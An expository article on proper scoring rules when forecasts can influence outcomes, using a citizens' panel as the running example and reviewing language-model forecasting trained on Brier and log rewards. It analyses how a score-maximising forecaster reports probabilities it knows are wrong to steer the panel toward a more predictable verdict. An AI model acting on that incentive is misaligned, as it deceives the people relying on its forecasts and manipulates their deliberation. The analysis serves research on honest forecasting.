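# Proper scoring rules when a forecast can change what people conclude on reflection

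## Scoring forecasts of what people endorse after reflection

A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster on the probability it reported and the outcome that followed, so that the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what it believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, and developers now use the same formula to train language models to state probabilities. The rule is guaranteed to reward honest reporting only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. This condition is easy to overlook because weather forecasts satisfy it, since predicting rain doesn't change whether it rains.

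Reflective endorsement is what a person or group accepts after informed and unhurried deliberation. A forecast of it can reach people before they have come to a conclusion. Suppose a forecaster reports the probability that a citizens' panel will endorse a proposal, before the panel hears evidence, argues and votes. If the members learn the forecast, some may vote differently because of it.

### Why anyone would forecast a deliberation

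Finding out directly what people think on reflection takes a lot of work. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the purpose as learning what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) stresses that the public's considered judgment is therefore counterfactual, because it belongs to a better informed public than the one that exists.

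The expense limits how often anyone can run such a process, and a language model looks like a cheap alternative. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, call the models "a tempting substitute". Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, imagine a government agency that uses a model instead of citizens' panels to assess a new tax policy. The agency assigns the model 10,000 demographic profiles, shows each one balanced arguments and counts how the opinions shift.

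In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), a joint project of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the research organisation Ought, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict people's slow judgments with the help of their fast ones, because slow judgments are expensive to collect. If finding the errors in a recorded lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, collecting millions of such judgments is impractical, while thirty-second reactions cost very little. The team collected 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks: comparing quantities by rough estimation (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?) and judging whether politicians' statements were true, with web search allowed. On both tasks, people could revise their answers as they had more time. For the political statements, they gave a first judgment within 30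 seconds, then could revise it during the next 90 seconds and again during another 360.

The algorithms had to predict the last of these answers and did so poorly. On the political statements, the best method had a mean squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.137 for guessing 50% every time. On the quantities, it had 0.098 against 0.138. That method pooled everybody's answers to a question and ignored both its wording and the person answering, so it couldn't help with a question that nobody had yet answered. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset was at fault. A few extra minutes changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped, differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and each task had fewer than 2,500 questions. Ought had told its volunteers that the goal was to help build systems that "predict human preferences after deliberation". The project's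 web page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, now lists the data-collection site as discontinued.

More recent attempts use language models, often to simulate the people themselves. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned models to stand in for particular individuals as a group looked for a statement it could agree on, and reported that this was feasible. In tests, simulations have matched real deliberative polls poorly. Jang and colleagues simulated South Korea's 2017 poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among real panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the materials and 59.2% after a three-day session. For each of six models, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' records. Before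 the simulated citizens received any information, their support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across the models. After the simulated debates, all six groups had a majority for halting, the opposite of the real result.

Wali and Tayyab compared voters simulated by five models, all released before 2026, with the 526 American voters who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 event. On questions about the other party's competence and honesty, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. Among voters simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, it rose by 0.50 points. With three other models it fell five to seven times as much as it did among the real voters, and with the fifth it barely changed. The real voters met for structured discussion, while the simulated voters only read briefings, which may explain part of the mismatch.

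These are failures of simulation, and a forecaster need not simulate anybody. It can read the proposal, look up how similar panels voted and report one number. When Jang and colleagues asked their six models directly what the Shin-Kori panel had recommended, all six answered correctly. The outcome was years old, so this shows recall rather than foresight, but it also shows that the conclusions of a model's simulated citizens can differ from the model's direct answer. The forecasts discussed from here on give the probability of a single event, such as the panel recommending that construction resume. This probability is different from the share of the panel that favoured resuming, which was about 59%.

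### Scoring rules and properness

Write p for the reported probability that the panel will endorse the proposal, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S(p, y) assigns a payment to each combination. The two most common are

Brier score: S(p, y) = −(p − y)²

Logarithmic score: S(p, y) = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The Brier and logarithmic scores are at most zero, and higher is better. (Many papers omit the Brier score's minus sign and report the squared error, so lower is better.) The Brier score is never below −1, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit. A forecaster that gives probability zero to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of −∞.

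The forecaster has to choose p before it knows y, so what matters is its expected score, the average of the two possible payments weighted by their probabilities. If the panel will endorse with probability q, the expected score of reporting p is

S(p; q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives these definitions for any number of outcomes. Both rules above are strictly proper, but many natural-looking formulas are not. Suppose the payment is p when the panel endorses and 1 − p when it rejects. If q = 0.6, the expected payment is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1, so a forecaster that believes the probability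 is 0.6 would report 1.

Take a panel that will endorse the proposal with probability 0.6 and that never sees the forecast. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.6 earns −0.16 if the panel endorses and −0.36 if it rejects, which averages to −0.24. A report of 0.7 earns −0.09 or −0.49, which averages to −0.25. Shading the number upwards helps in the more likely case and costs more than it gains in the other. The logarithmic score ranks the two reports the same way, at about −0.673 and −0.696. For the Brier score a little algebra gives the general result:

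S(p; q) = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. The second term, 0.24 for this panel, measures how unpredictable the panel is. The forecaster's report can't change the second term as long as q stays fixed.

### Training language models on these scores

A scoring rule needs only a report and an outcome, so it is a convenient reward for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used a logarithmic reward to train a model to state its confidence in its own answers, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) used a Brier reward for a similar purpose.

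In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events in the world, using questions from the prediction market Polymarket and the Brier score as the reward. Combining seven runs gave a squared error of 0.190 on 1,265 new questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) reported a 27% improvement in Brier score for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes in the same way.

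A forecaster's best report is the same under every strictly proper scoring rule, but a model with finite training learns to forecast differently under each. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one model five times on over 7,000 questions drawn from the news, changing only the rule. The Brier-trained version had the lowest squared error, at 0.1648, compared with 0.1653 for the logarithmic version and 0.1861 for the untrained model. The logarithmic version was the best calibrated, meaning that its probabilities most closely matched how often the events happened. The main comparison used a single run per rule, so the difference in squared error between the top two means little, but the gain over the untrained model is much larger.

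The training method can also undermine a proper rule's incentive for honest forecasts. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer a question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that the division shifts the target forecast, because rewards may vary more under one outcome than under another. For the panel, their formula puts the new target near 0.69 when sampled forecasts are bunched tightly around 0.6, and the target moves further once the forecasts reach it. The same problem had already appeared in the 2025 Polymarket experiments, where 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Both teams left the division out of their preferred methods.

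### McCarthy's assumption

Everything so far treats q as a fact about the panel that the forecaster tries to match. McCarthy's "Measures of the value of information" (1956) explicitly states the condition that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this passage in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and observe that most later work on scoring rules takes the condition for granted.

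Training on past events satisfies the assumption that a forecast does not affect the outcome. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* is whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 2026. The model receives only news from before a cutoff date, and a separate system determines the answer from later news without access to the forecast. The election was over before training began, so the model's forecast could not have influenced voters.

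A forecast about a live panel has no such protection. It can be scored only if the panel meets, because a forecast that replaces the deliberation has no outcome to be scored against. But if the panel meets, its members could read the forecast and change the result. Each of them has far more influence than a single reader has in a national election, because the panel is small and its members' votes determine the outcome.

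The forecast could reach members in several ways. The organisers might print it in the briefing materials, or an official might publish it to show that the proposal has support. Newspapers might also report it. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run and whose readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Or a member might ask an AI assistant about the proposal the evening before the vote and get an answer that draws on the forecast. Researchers already measure assistants' influence on opinion, and *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls on the same topics as the standard of comparison.

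### The response function

Once the panel can read the forecast, a response function f(p) replaces the single probability q. It gives the probability that the panel endorses the proposal after reading the forecast p. Forecasts that change the probability of what they predict are called performative. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f but the person paying for the forecast does not. This is a demanding assumption about the forecaster, but a natural one for studying what a very capable system would report.

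The simplest useful case is a straight line:

f(p) = 0.6 + a(p − 0.6)

The slope a is the change in the probability of endorsement per unit change in the forecast. When a = 0, the panel ignores the forecast and McCarthy's assumption holds. Because the probability must stay between 0 and 1 for every forecast, a must be between −2/3 and 1 for this line.

| Forecast the panel reads | Endorsement if a = 0.5 | Endorsement if a = 0 | Endorsement if a = −0.5 |
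|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

A positive slope means the panel follows the forecast. Members might take a high number as evidence that the arguments for the proposal are good, or they might prefer to be on the winning side. A negative slope means the panel reacts against the forecast, perhaps because members resent having their verdict announced in advance, or because opponents argue harder when they expect to lose. Boeken and colleagues give a public health example in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads officials to impose social distancing, and the predicted rise does not happen.

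A panel can move toward a forecast without making it accurate. With a slope of a = 0.5, a forecast of 0.7 raises the probability of endorsement from 0.6 to 0.65, so the forecast is still too high. A forecast is a fixed point if it is accurate once the panel has read it, so that f(p) = p. On this line, the only fixed point is 0.6 unless a = 1, in which case every forecast is a fixed point. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. If f is discontinuous, it may have none. For example, if the panel is certain to reject the proposal after reading a forecast above one half and certain to endorse it otherwise, no forecast can be accurate.

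Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast p as honest if it is a fixed point, because a reader could draw no useful conclusion from the report if the gap between p and f(p) could be of any size. They also show that proper scoring rules, in general, stop rewarding honesty in this sense once the forecast influences what it predicts.

The panel in the example would endorse the proposal with probability 0.6 whether it saw no forecast or a forecast of 0.6. Real panels may not have this property. Another panel might endorse with probability 0.5 if it saw no forecast and still have its fixed point at 0.6, because seeing any forecast changes the discussion. For someone who wants to know what that panel would conclude without a forecast, the right answer is 0.5, but a published forecast of 0.5 would be inaccurate.

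## Which forecast earns the best score when the panel reads it

In the running example, the accurate forecast is 0.6, with an expected Brier score of −0.24. If the panel responds to the forecast, the forecaster can score higher by reporting a different number. A forecaster that knows the response function and aims only to maximize its expected score will therefore report a probability it knows to be wrong. The error ranges from almost zero to more than 0.2, depending on how closely the panel follows the forecast.

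### Error and variance

The formula for the expected Brier score still holds when the panel reads the forecast, but q is now f(p):

S(p; f(p)) = −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p))

The forecaster loses points through error, (p − f(p))², and variance, f(p)(1 − f(p)). If the panel responds to the forecast, changing p changes both. Variance is highest, at 0.25, when the panel is equally likely to endorse or reject, and it falls to zero as either verdict becomes certain. The forecaster therefore gains by making the verdict more predictable. Boeken and colleagues describe this as manipulation towards problems with lower entropy, a general measure of unpredictability that equals the variance under the Brier score.

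A small enough step away from the accurate forecast always improves the expected score, provided that it moves the panel towards the likelier verdict. For example, an error of 0.01 worsens the score by only 0.0001 points, while raising the probability of endorsement from 0.60 to 0.61 cuts the variance by 0.0021. This is because the squared error has zero slope where the error is zero, while the variance is already falling at a probability of 0.6.

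### The panel at slope 0.3

Suppose the panel follows the forecast with a slope of 0.3, so that f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6), and the forecaster overstates the probability by d, reporting 0.6 + d. The panel then endorses with probability 0.6 + 0.3d. The forecast is too high by 0.7d, which costs 0.49d² in error. The variance becomes (0.6 + 0.3d)(0.4 − 0.3d), or 0.24 − 0.06d − 0.09d². Together these give

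S = −0.24 + 0.06d − 0.4d²

The expected score is highest at d = 0.075, where the report is 0.675 and a panel that reads it endorses with probability 0.6225. Compared with the accurate report of 0.6, the error rises from zero to about 0.0028, but the variance falls from 0.24 to about 0.2350, so the expected score rises from −0.24 to −0.23775. Every report between 0.6 and 0.75 has a higher expected score than the accurate one.

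The term 0.06d comes from the forecaster's stake in endorsement. A forecaster that reports 0.6 scores 0.2 points higher if the panel endorses than if it rejects, so its stake is 0.2 points. Raising the forecast by d raises the probability of endorsement by 0.3d, and 0.2 times 0.3d is 0.06d. A Brier-scored forecaster has a stake in the outcome whenever it reports anything except one half, but the stake does no harm as long as the forecaster can't influence the outcome.

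The gain in score is less than 1% of the original loss. The effect on the panel is easier to notice, since 22 or 23 more panels out of a thousand like this one would endorse the proposal.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same trade-off for machine-learning models in general. One of their examples is a bank that charges a high interest rate because it predicts that a borrower may default, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss once its own effect on the data counts, and performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one of two cases, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ and the coin comes up heads with probability ½ + μ + aθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and a is the strength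 of the model's influence. The optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2a), and the stable θ is μ/(1 − a). The panel fits this case with a = 0.3 and μ = 0.07, because it would endorse with probability 0.57 after reading a forecast of one half. The optimal θ is then 0.175 and the stable θ is 0.1, which correspond to forecasts of 0.675 and 0.6.

A person who asks for a forecast of reflective endorsement wants to learn what the panel will conclude, and has no reason to want the panel to be easier to predict. In many other uses of machine learning, the operator wants low loss, and Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of evaluation a natural objective. One could defend the report of 0.675 on the same grounds, since its average squared distance from the outcome is smaller than it would be for a report of 0.6, but this is partly because the report changed the outcome.

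### Stronger, weaker and negative responses

For a general slope a, the same steps give

S = −0.24 + 0.2a·d − (1 − 2a)d²

and the best overstatement is d = 0.1a/(1 − 2a), as long as the report stays at or below 1. The accurate forecast of 0.6 earns −0.24 at every slope.

| Slope a | Best report | Endorsement once the panel reads it | Report minus truth | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.581 | 0.606 | −0.024 | −0.2394 |
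| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | −0.2400 |
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.011 | −0.2399 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.053 | −0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.120 | −0.2320 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.840 | 0.160 | −0.1600 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.040 | −0.0400 |

As the slope increases, the overstatement grows slowly at first and then very quickly. The best report reaches 1 at a slope of 4/9 and stays there for steeper slopes. With a slope of 0.6, the forecaster reports that the panel is certain to endorse, while the true probability is 0.84. This report has an expected loss a third smaller than the accurate forecast would, so the incentive to overstate is no longer slight. If the panel already leans strongly one way, a smaller slope is enough to make the best report extreme. With a fixed point of 0.9 instead of 0.6, that slope would be 1/6.

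When the slope is one half or more, the forecast also loses most of its information, because the best report is 1 for every panel with a fixed point above one half and 0 for every panel with a fixed point below one half. Panels with fixed points of 0.51 and 0.99 would both read that endorsement is certain.

The error is largest at a slope of 4/9, where the forecaster reports 1 and the true probability is 0.78. It shrinks at steeper slopes because the panel's probability of endorsing moves most of the way to the forecast. At a slope of 0.9, the forecast raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.96, so the report is off by only 0.04. Someone who checked published forecasts against results would therefore rate the forecaster as nearly accurate in the case where it influenced the panel most.

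If the panel reacts against forecasts, the forecaster scores best by understating the probability of endorsement. At a slope of −0.3, the best report is 0.58125, and the panel then endorses with probability 0.605625. The distortion is smaller than at +0.3 because the panel moves away from the report, so the error grows faster as the report moves away from 0.6. Understating pushes the probability of endorsement slightly above 0.6, which makes the panel more predictable. A reader who didn't know the sign of the slope couldn't tell whether 0.58125 was too high or too low.

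The logarithmic score has the same problem, though its optimum is less extreme. At a slope of 0.3, the best report is about 0.666. At 0.6, it is about 0.90, although the true probability is then 0.78. The forecaster never reports 1 in these cases, because that report would score −∞ if the panel rejected the proposal.

### Every strictly proper rule has the problem

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that neither the Brier score nor the straight-line response is to blame. Their proofs use a way of writing scoring rules that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster that reports p when p is the truth, and let g(p) be the forecaster's stake, the score it gets if the panel endorses minus the score it gets if the panel rejects. Then

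S(p; q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

For a given report p, the expected score is a straight line in q that touches the curve G at q = p. A rule is strictly proper when G is strictly convex. G then bends upwards everywhere, so each line lies below the curve except where it touches. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1.

Their Proposition 1 shows that for every strictly proper rule and every point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has that point as its only fixed point but under which a different report scores higher. The slope of this function stays below 1, so it represents a panel that dampens the forecast's influence.

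The proof starts from a panel that believes whatever it reads, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then accurate, and a report of p earns G(p). Because G bends upwards, it has no maximum in the interior, so whichever interior point we choose, some other report p′ earns more. The proof then makes the panel follow the report slightly less closely, by tilting the line f(p) = p around the chosen point so that this point is the only accurate forecast. The report p′ is now inaccurate, but its expected score changes continuously with the tilt, so p′ still earns more than the chosen point if the tilt is small enough.

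The panel with a slope of 0.9 is an example. Its only fixed point is 0.6, which earns −0.24 under the Brier score. A report of 0.9 leads to endorsement with probability 0.87, so it is wrong by 0.03 but earns a higher score, −0.114.

Proposition 1 guarantees only one bad response function for each rule and fixed point, but Theorem 2 shows that such cases are not rare among smooth responses. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a response function drawn at random from a large family of smooth curves. They assume that the curves and the scoring rule are twice differentiable, and that a curve's height and slope at each point have a bounded joint probability density, so no exact combination of the two has a positive probability. Then, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and score-maximising.

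The reason is a balance that must hold at any best report between 0 and 1. If the forecaster raises its report slightly, its score changes through accuracy at the rate g′(p)(f(p) − p) and through influence on the panel at the rate f′(p)g(p), where the dash marks a derivative. At the best report these must cancel, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p)

The left side of the formula is the error. The right side contains the panel's slope, the forecaster's stake, and the rate at which the stake changes with the report. For the Brier score, the formula reduces to p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½). With a slope of 0.3 and a report of 0.675, the error is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, as in the worked example.

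The error is zero only if the stake or the slope is zero at the fixed point. The stake can be zero at no more than one report, which is one half for the Brier score, and a randomly drawn curve has probability zero of crossing the diagonal exactly there. For the slope to be zero where the curve crosses the diagonal, a single number p would have to satisfy two unrelated equations. This also has probability zero for the families of curves in the theorem.

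Theorem 2 matters less in practice than "almost never" suggests. Its assumptions exclude any family in which the panel might ignore the forecast completely, because a slope of exactly zero would then have positive probability. For example, honest reporting is still best for panels that never see the forecast. The theorem also doesn't show how far the best report is from the honest one. If the slope in the running example were 0.01, the best report would be about 0.601, and the difference would be negligible.

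Boeken and colleagues have since proved a related impossibility result for conditional forecasts. Ordinary scoring rules can reward false reports of such forecasts even when the quantity being forecast doesn't depend on the forecast.

### How large the error can get

Theorem 3 limits the error. In the two-outcome case, let L be the steepest slope of the response function in either direction. Then the best report satisfies

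|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |g(p)| / g′(p)

To prove the bound, we move the forecaster's best report p slightly towards the truth, f(p). This can't raise the score, because the report was already the best. The move improves accuracy, which adds the size of the error times g′(p) to the score. It may also shift the panel in an unfavourable direction, which subtracts at most L times the stake. The gain therefore can't exceed the loss, and dividing by g′(p) gives the bound. The argument also covers reports of 0 and 1, because a move towards f(p) stays between 0 and 1.

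For the Brier score the bound is L·|p − ½|, which is never more than L/2. With L = 0.3, no score-maximising forecaster can be wrong by more than 0.15, whatever the shape of the response. Someone who knows L can do better after seeing the report. A report of 0.55 must lie within 0.015 of the truth, while a report of 0.95 could be wrong by 0.135. For a panel choosing among n options, Oesterheld and colleagues measure the straight-line distance between the reported list of probabilities and the true one, and their bound is L√((n − 1)/n). With five options this is about 0.89L. (With two options it is about 0.71L, the same limit as L/2, because their distance counts the error on both outcomes.)

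These bounds require the response function to be differentiable at the best report. They don't apply to a panel that is certain to endorse after reading a forecast of one half or less and certain to reject after reading a higher one. Under the Brier score, the best report for that panel is exactly one half, where the response function jumps. The panel then endorses with certainty, so the forecast is wrong by 0.5 even though the response function is flat everywhere else.

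Theorem 4 limits how far the best report can be from the fixed point, p*, when L is below 1. The distance from p to p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. The distance from f(p) to p* is in turn at most L times the distance from p to p*, because p* is itself a point on the response function. It follows that

|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| / (1 − L)

In the worked example, dividing the error of 0.0525 by 1 − L, which is 0.7, gives exactly 0.075, the distance between 0.675 and 0.6. If only the slope L is known, the Brier bound is L/(2(1 − L)). This is about 0.21 at a slope of 0.3 and 0.5 at a slope of 0.5. At slopes of two thirds or more, the bound is at least 1, so it excludes nothing.

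A better proof could not make the bound useful for slopes close to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper rule, the best report can lie almost at the opposite end of the scale from the only fixed point. The response function in their example starts at 0.024, rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and then stays flat. If the panel reads a forecast of 0.8, it endorses with probability 0.8, and the forecaster earns an expected Brier score of −0.16. If the forecaster reports 0 instead, the panel endorses with probability only 0.024, and the expected score rises to −0.024. The forecaster therefore does better with an almost accurate forecast that makes rejection nearly certain, even though a forecast of 0.8 would have made endorsement likely. It has this influence even though the response function has only one fixed point. With several, it could also choose among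 accurate forecasts, which would give it more influence.

### Drift and reversion

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached similar conclusions for two response functions. In the drift model, the probability moves part of the way from its original value towards the forecast. This is the straight line of the running example, with a slope between 0 and 1. Chan suggests inflation as an example, since people who read that prices will rise may buy early and push prices up. In the reversion model, an extreme forecast pulls the probability towards one half. A prediction that a candidate is nearly certain to win might keep that candidate's supporters at home and make the election closer.

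Chan counts a report as honest if it equals the original probability, before the forecast has had any effect. The first two propositions concern strictly proper rules that treat the two outcomes alike. Under both drift and reversion, honest reporting is not even a local maximum of the expected score unless the original probability is 0, ½ or 1. At any other probability, an arbitrarily small change in the right direction raises the expected score, so a system that improves its forecasts by small adjustments would move away from the honest report even if it started there.

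For drift, the proof takes the derivative of the expected score at the honest report. Because the rule is strictly proper, the accuracy part of the derivative is zero there, leaving the slope times the stake. In the running example with slope 0.3, that is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The stake is zero only at one half, where a symmetric rule gives the same score for either outcome. Chan also allows the person paying for the forecast to fine a forecaster caught misreporting, but the expected fine is flat at the honest report too, so no fine makes honesty exactly optimal under these rules.

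Chan's third proposition gives the best report under drift and the Brier score. Without fines, and for slopes below one half, it is

p + a(2p − 1)/(2 − 4a)

where p is now the original probability. With p = 0.6 and a = 0.3 this is again 0.675. The forecaster exaggerates in whichever direction the panel already leans, overstating probabilities above one half and understating those below.

The exception at one half depends on both the scoring rule and the slope. An asymmetric rule can have its point of zero stake elsewhere, or have no such point. Under the Brier score, when the panel's fixed point is one half, reporting one half is optimal only while the slope is below one half. At a slope of 0.6, it is the worst possible report. It scores −0.25, whereas a report of either 0 or 1 scores −0.20, because moving away from one half in either direction makes the panel more predictable, and this raises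 the score by more than the added error lowers it.

Under reversion, the distortion changes direction. If the panel's original probability of endorsing is 0.6, Chan's formula becomes f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4(p − ½)². The best Brier report is about 0.590, and the panel then endorses with probability 0.597. The forecaster does better by reporting slightly less than the true probability because a more confident forecast would make the verdict less predictable.

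Part of this shift is correction rather than manipulation. A panel that read 0.6 would endorse with probability 0.596, so the report that Chan calls honest is inaccurate. The accurate forecast, by Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, is about 0.5963. Any accurate forecaster would therefore make a little over a third of the shift from 0.6 to 0.590, and the rest comes from the incentive to make the panel predictable. The result for drift is clearer evidence because the two definitions of honesty agree there. Chan acknowledges that treating every departure from the original probability as manipulation is too simple, because a forecaster may change the probability whatever it reports.

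In Chan's numerical comparison of the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores (the spherical score is another strictly proper rule), no rule always did the least damage. The logarithmic score did worst under reversion, and under drift no rule kept the best-scoring forecast closest to the honest one at every probability.

### What the forecaster has to know and do

These results all assume the forecaster knows the response function, but it doesn't need to be certain of it. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, it can average over whatever it is unsure about, because a report's expected score depends only on the average probability of endorsement. A forecaster that thinks the panel's slope is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 will report 0.675, just as if it knew the slope to be 0.3. If it thinks +0.3 and −0.3 are equally likely, the average slope is zero and it reports 0.6. Uncertainty about the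 panel's reactions therefore keeps the forecaster's report honest only when it has no idea which way the panel will move.

A forecaster would be slow to learn the panel's reaction from scores alone. At slope 0.3, a report of 0.675 and one of 0.6 differ by only 0.00225 points in average score, far less than the scores of individual panels vary. A forecaster that tried both reports would need about 30,000 panels for each, more than anyone convenes, before the difference reached two standard errors. A more realistic worry is a forecaster that works out the response from general knowledge of how people react to predictions, or from many other questions on which readers responded in similar ways. Trial and error also becomes more practical when the panel responds strongly. At slope 0.6, the advantage of reporting 1 is 0.08 points, which would reach two standard errors after about 90 panels for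 each report.

The forecaster must also choose its report by considering how each possible report would change the panel's response. A forecaster could know the whole response function and still only revise its report to match the probability that its last report produced. If it started at 0.675 and the response function had a slope of 0.3, the probability of endorsement would be 0.6225, and the forecaster would report that number next. The probability would then be 0.60675, and further revisions would approach 0.6.

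## When more than one forecast would come true

If a panel reacts strongly against forecasts, a forecaster that keeps revising its report to match the panel's latest response may never settle on a number, because each new report provokes a response that makes it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. Two papers from 1954 showed that an accurate public forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. But the same conditions allow several accurate forecasts for one panel, each leading to a different result, and a forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule prefers some of them to others.

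### The argument of 1954

In "The Predictability of Social Events" (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public prediction, unlike a private one that has no effect on events, can come true even though it changes what people do. Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections in "Bandwagon and underdog effects and the possibility of election predictions" (1954). A bandwagon effect, where voters join the side they expect to win, corresponds to a positive slope, and an underdog effect to a negative one.

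*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents Simon's argument as a drawing. The drawing is a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. A continuous curve runs from the panel's response to a forecast of 0, on the left edge, to its response to a forecast of 1, on the right edge. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no probability is above 1, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. For the panel with slope 0.3, the curve runs from 0.42 to 0.72 and meets the diagonal at 0.6.

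This follows from the intermediate value theorem and requires only that the response function be continuous. If the panel chooses among three or more options, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem. Under that theorem, any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded region without dents or holes into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The set of all possible probability lists is such a region. *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that the theorem's conditions are weak but that it guarantees only that a fixed point exists, not that it is unique or stable.

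The argument doesn't depend on whether repeated revisions converge. Suppose the panel's probability of endorsement falls by 1.5 points for each point the forecast rises, within the limits of 0 and 1. If a forecaster starts by reporting 0.62, the probability is 0.57. If it then reports 0.57, the probability becomes 0.645, and reporting 0.645 moves it to 0.5325. The corrections keep growing until the forecaster alternates between reporting 0, when the probability is 1, and reporting 1, when it is 0. A forecast of 0.6 would still have been exactly right, and a forecaster that knew the response function f could have found it at the start by solving f(p) = p.

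### When the response jumps

Critics have attacked the continuity assumption more than any other. In their Covid-19 example, Boeken and colleagues assume that officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents these infections, which otherwise always happen, so every forecast is wrong. In Simon's drawing, the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it.

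Such jumps are common where people act on thresholds. Perdomo's example is a school whose counsellors give extra attention to students with predicted probabilities below a fixed cutoff. The organisers of a citizens' panel could also create a jump, for instance by adding a day of discussion whenever the forecast falls below one half.

The physicist John Barrow objected to Simon's argument more broadly, writing in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". *Fixed points and free will*, a forum post, describes the simplest case of the difficulty. A deterministic agent with at least two available actions hears a forecast of its action before choosing. It may be built to always take a different action from the one forecast, in which case no forecast it could be given would come true.

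Barrow's objection is right for a forecast that names the verdict, but not always for a probability forecast, because the probability of a vote can change gradually even though the vote itself is discrete. Consider a panel with one contrarian member, who endorses the proposal if the forecast is below a threshold and rejects it otherwise. If the forecaster knows that the threshold is one half, no forecast is accurate. If it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, its probability of endorsement falls steadily over that range as the forecast rises. At a forecast of 0.6, the chance that the threshold is higher is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so the forecast matches what the forecaster believes will follow. Continuity is therefore easiest to defend when the forecaster is unsure how each member will react, and hardest to defend when the forecaster is very well informed,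 as the theorems about score-maximising reports assume.

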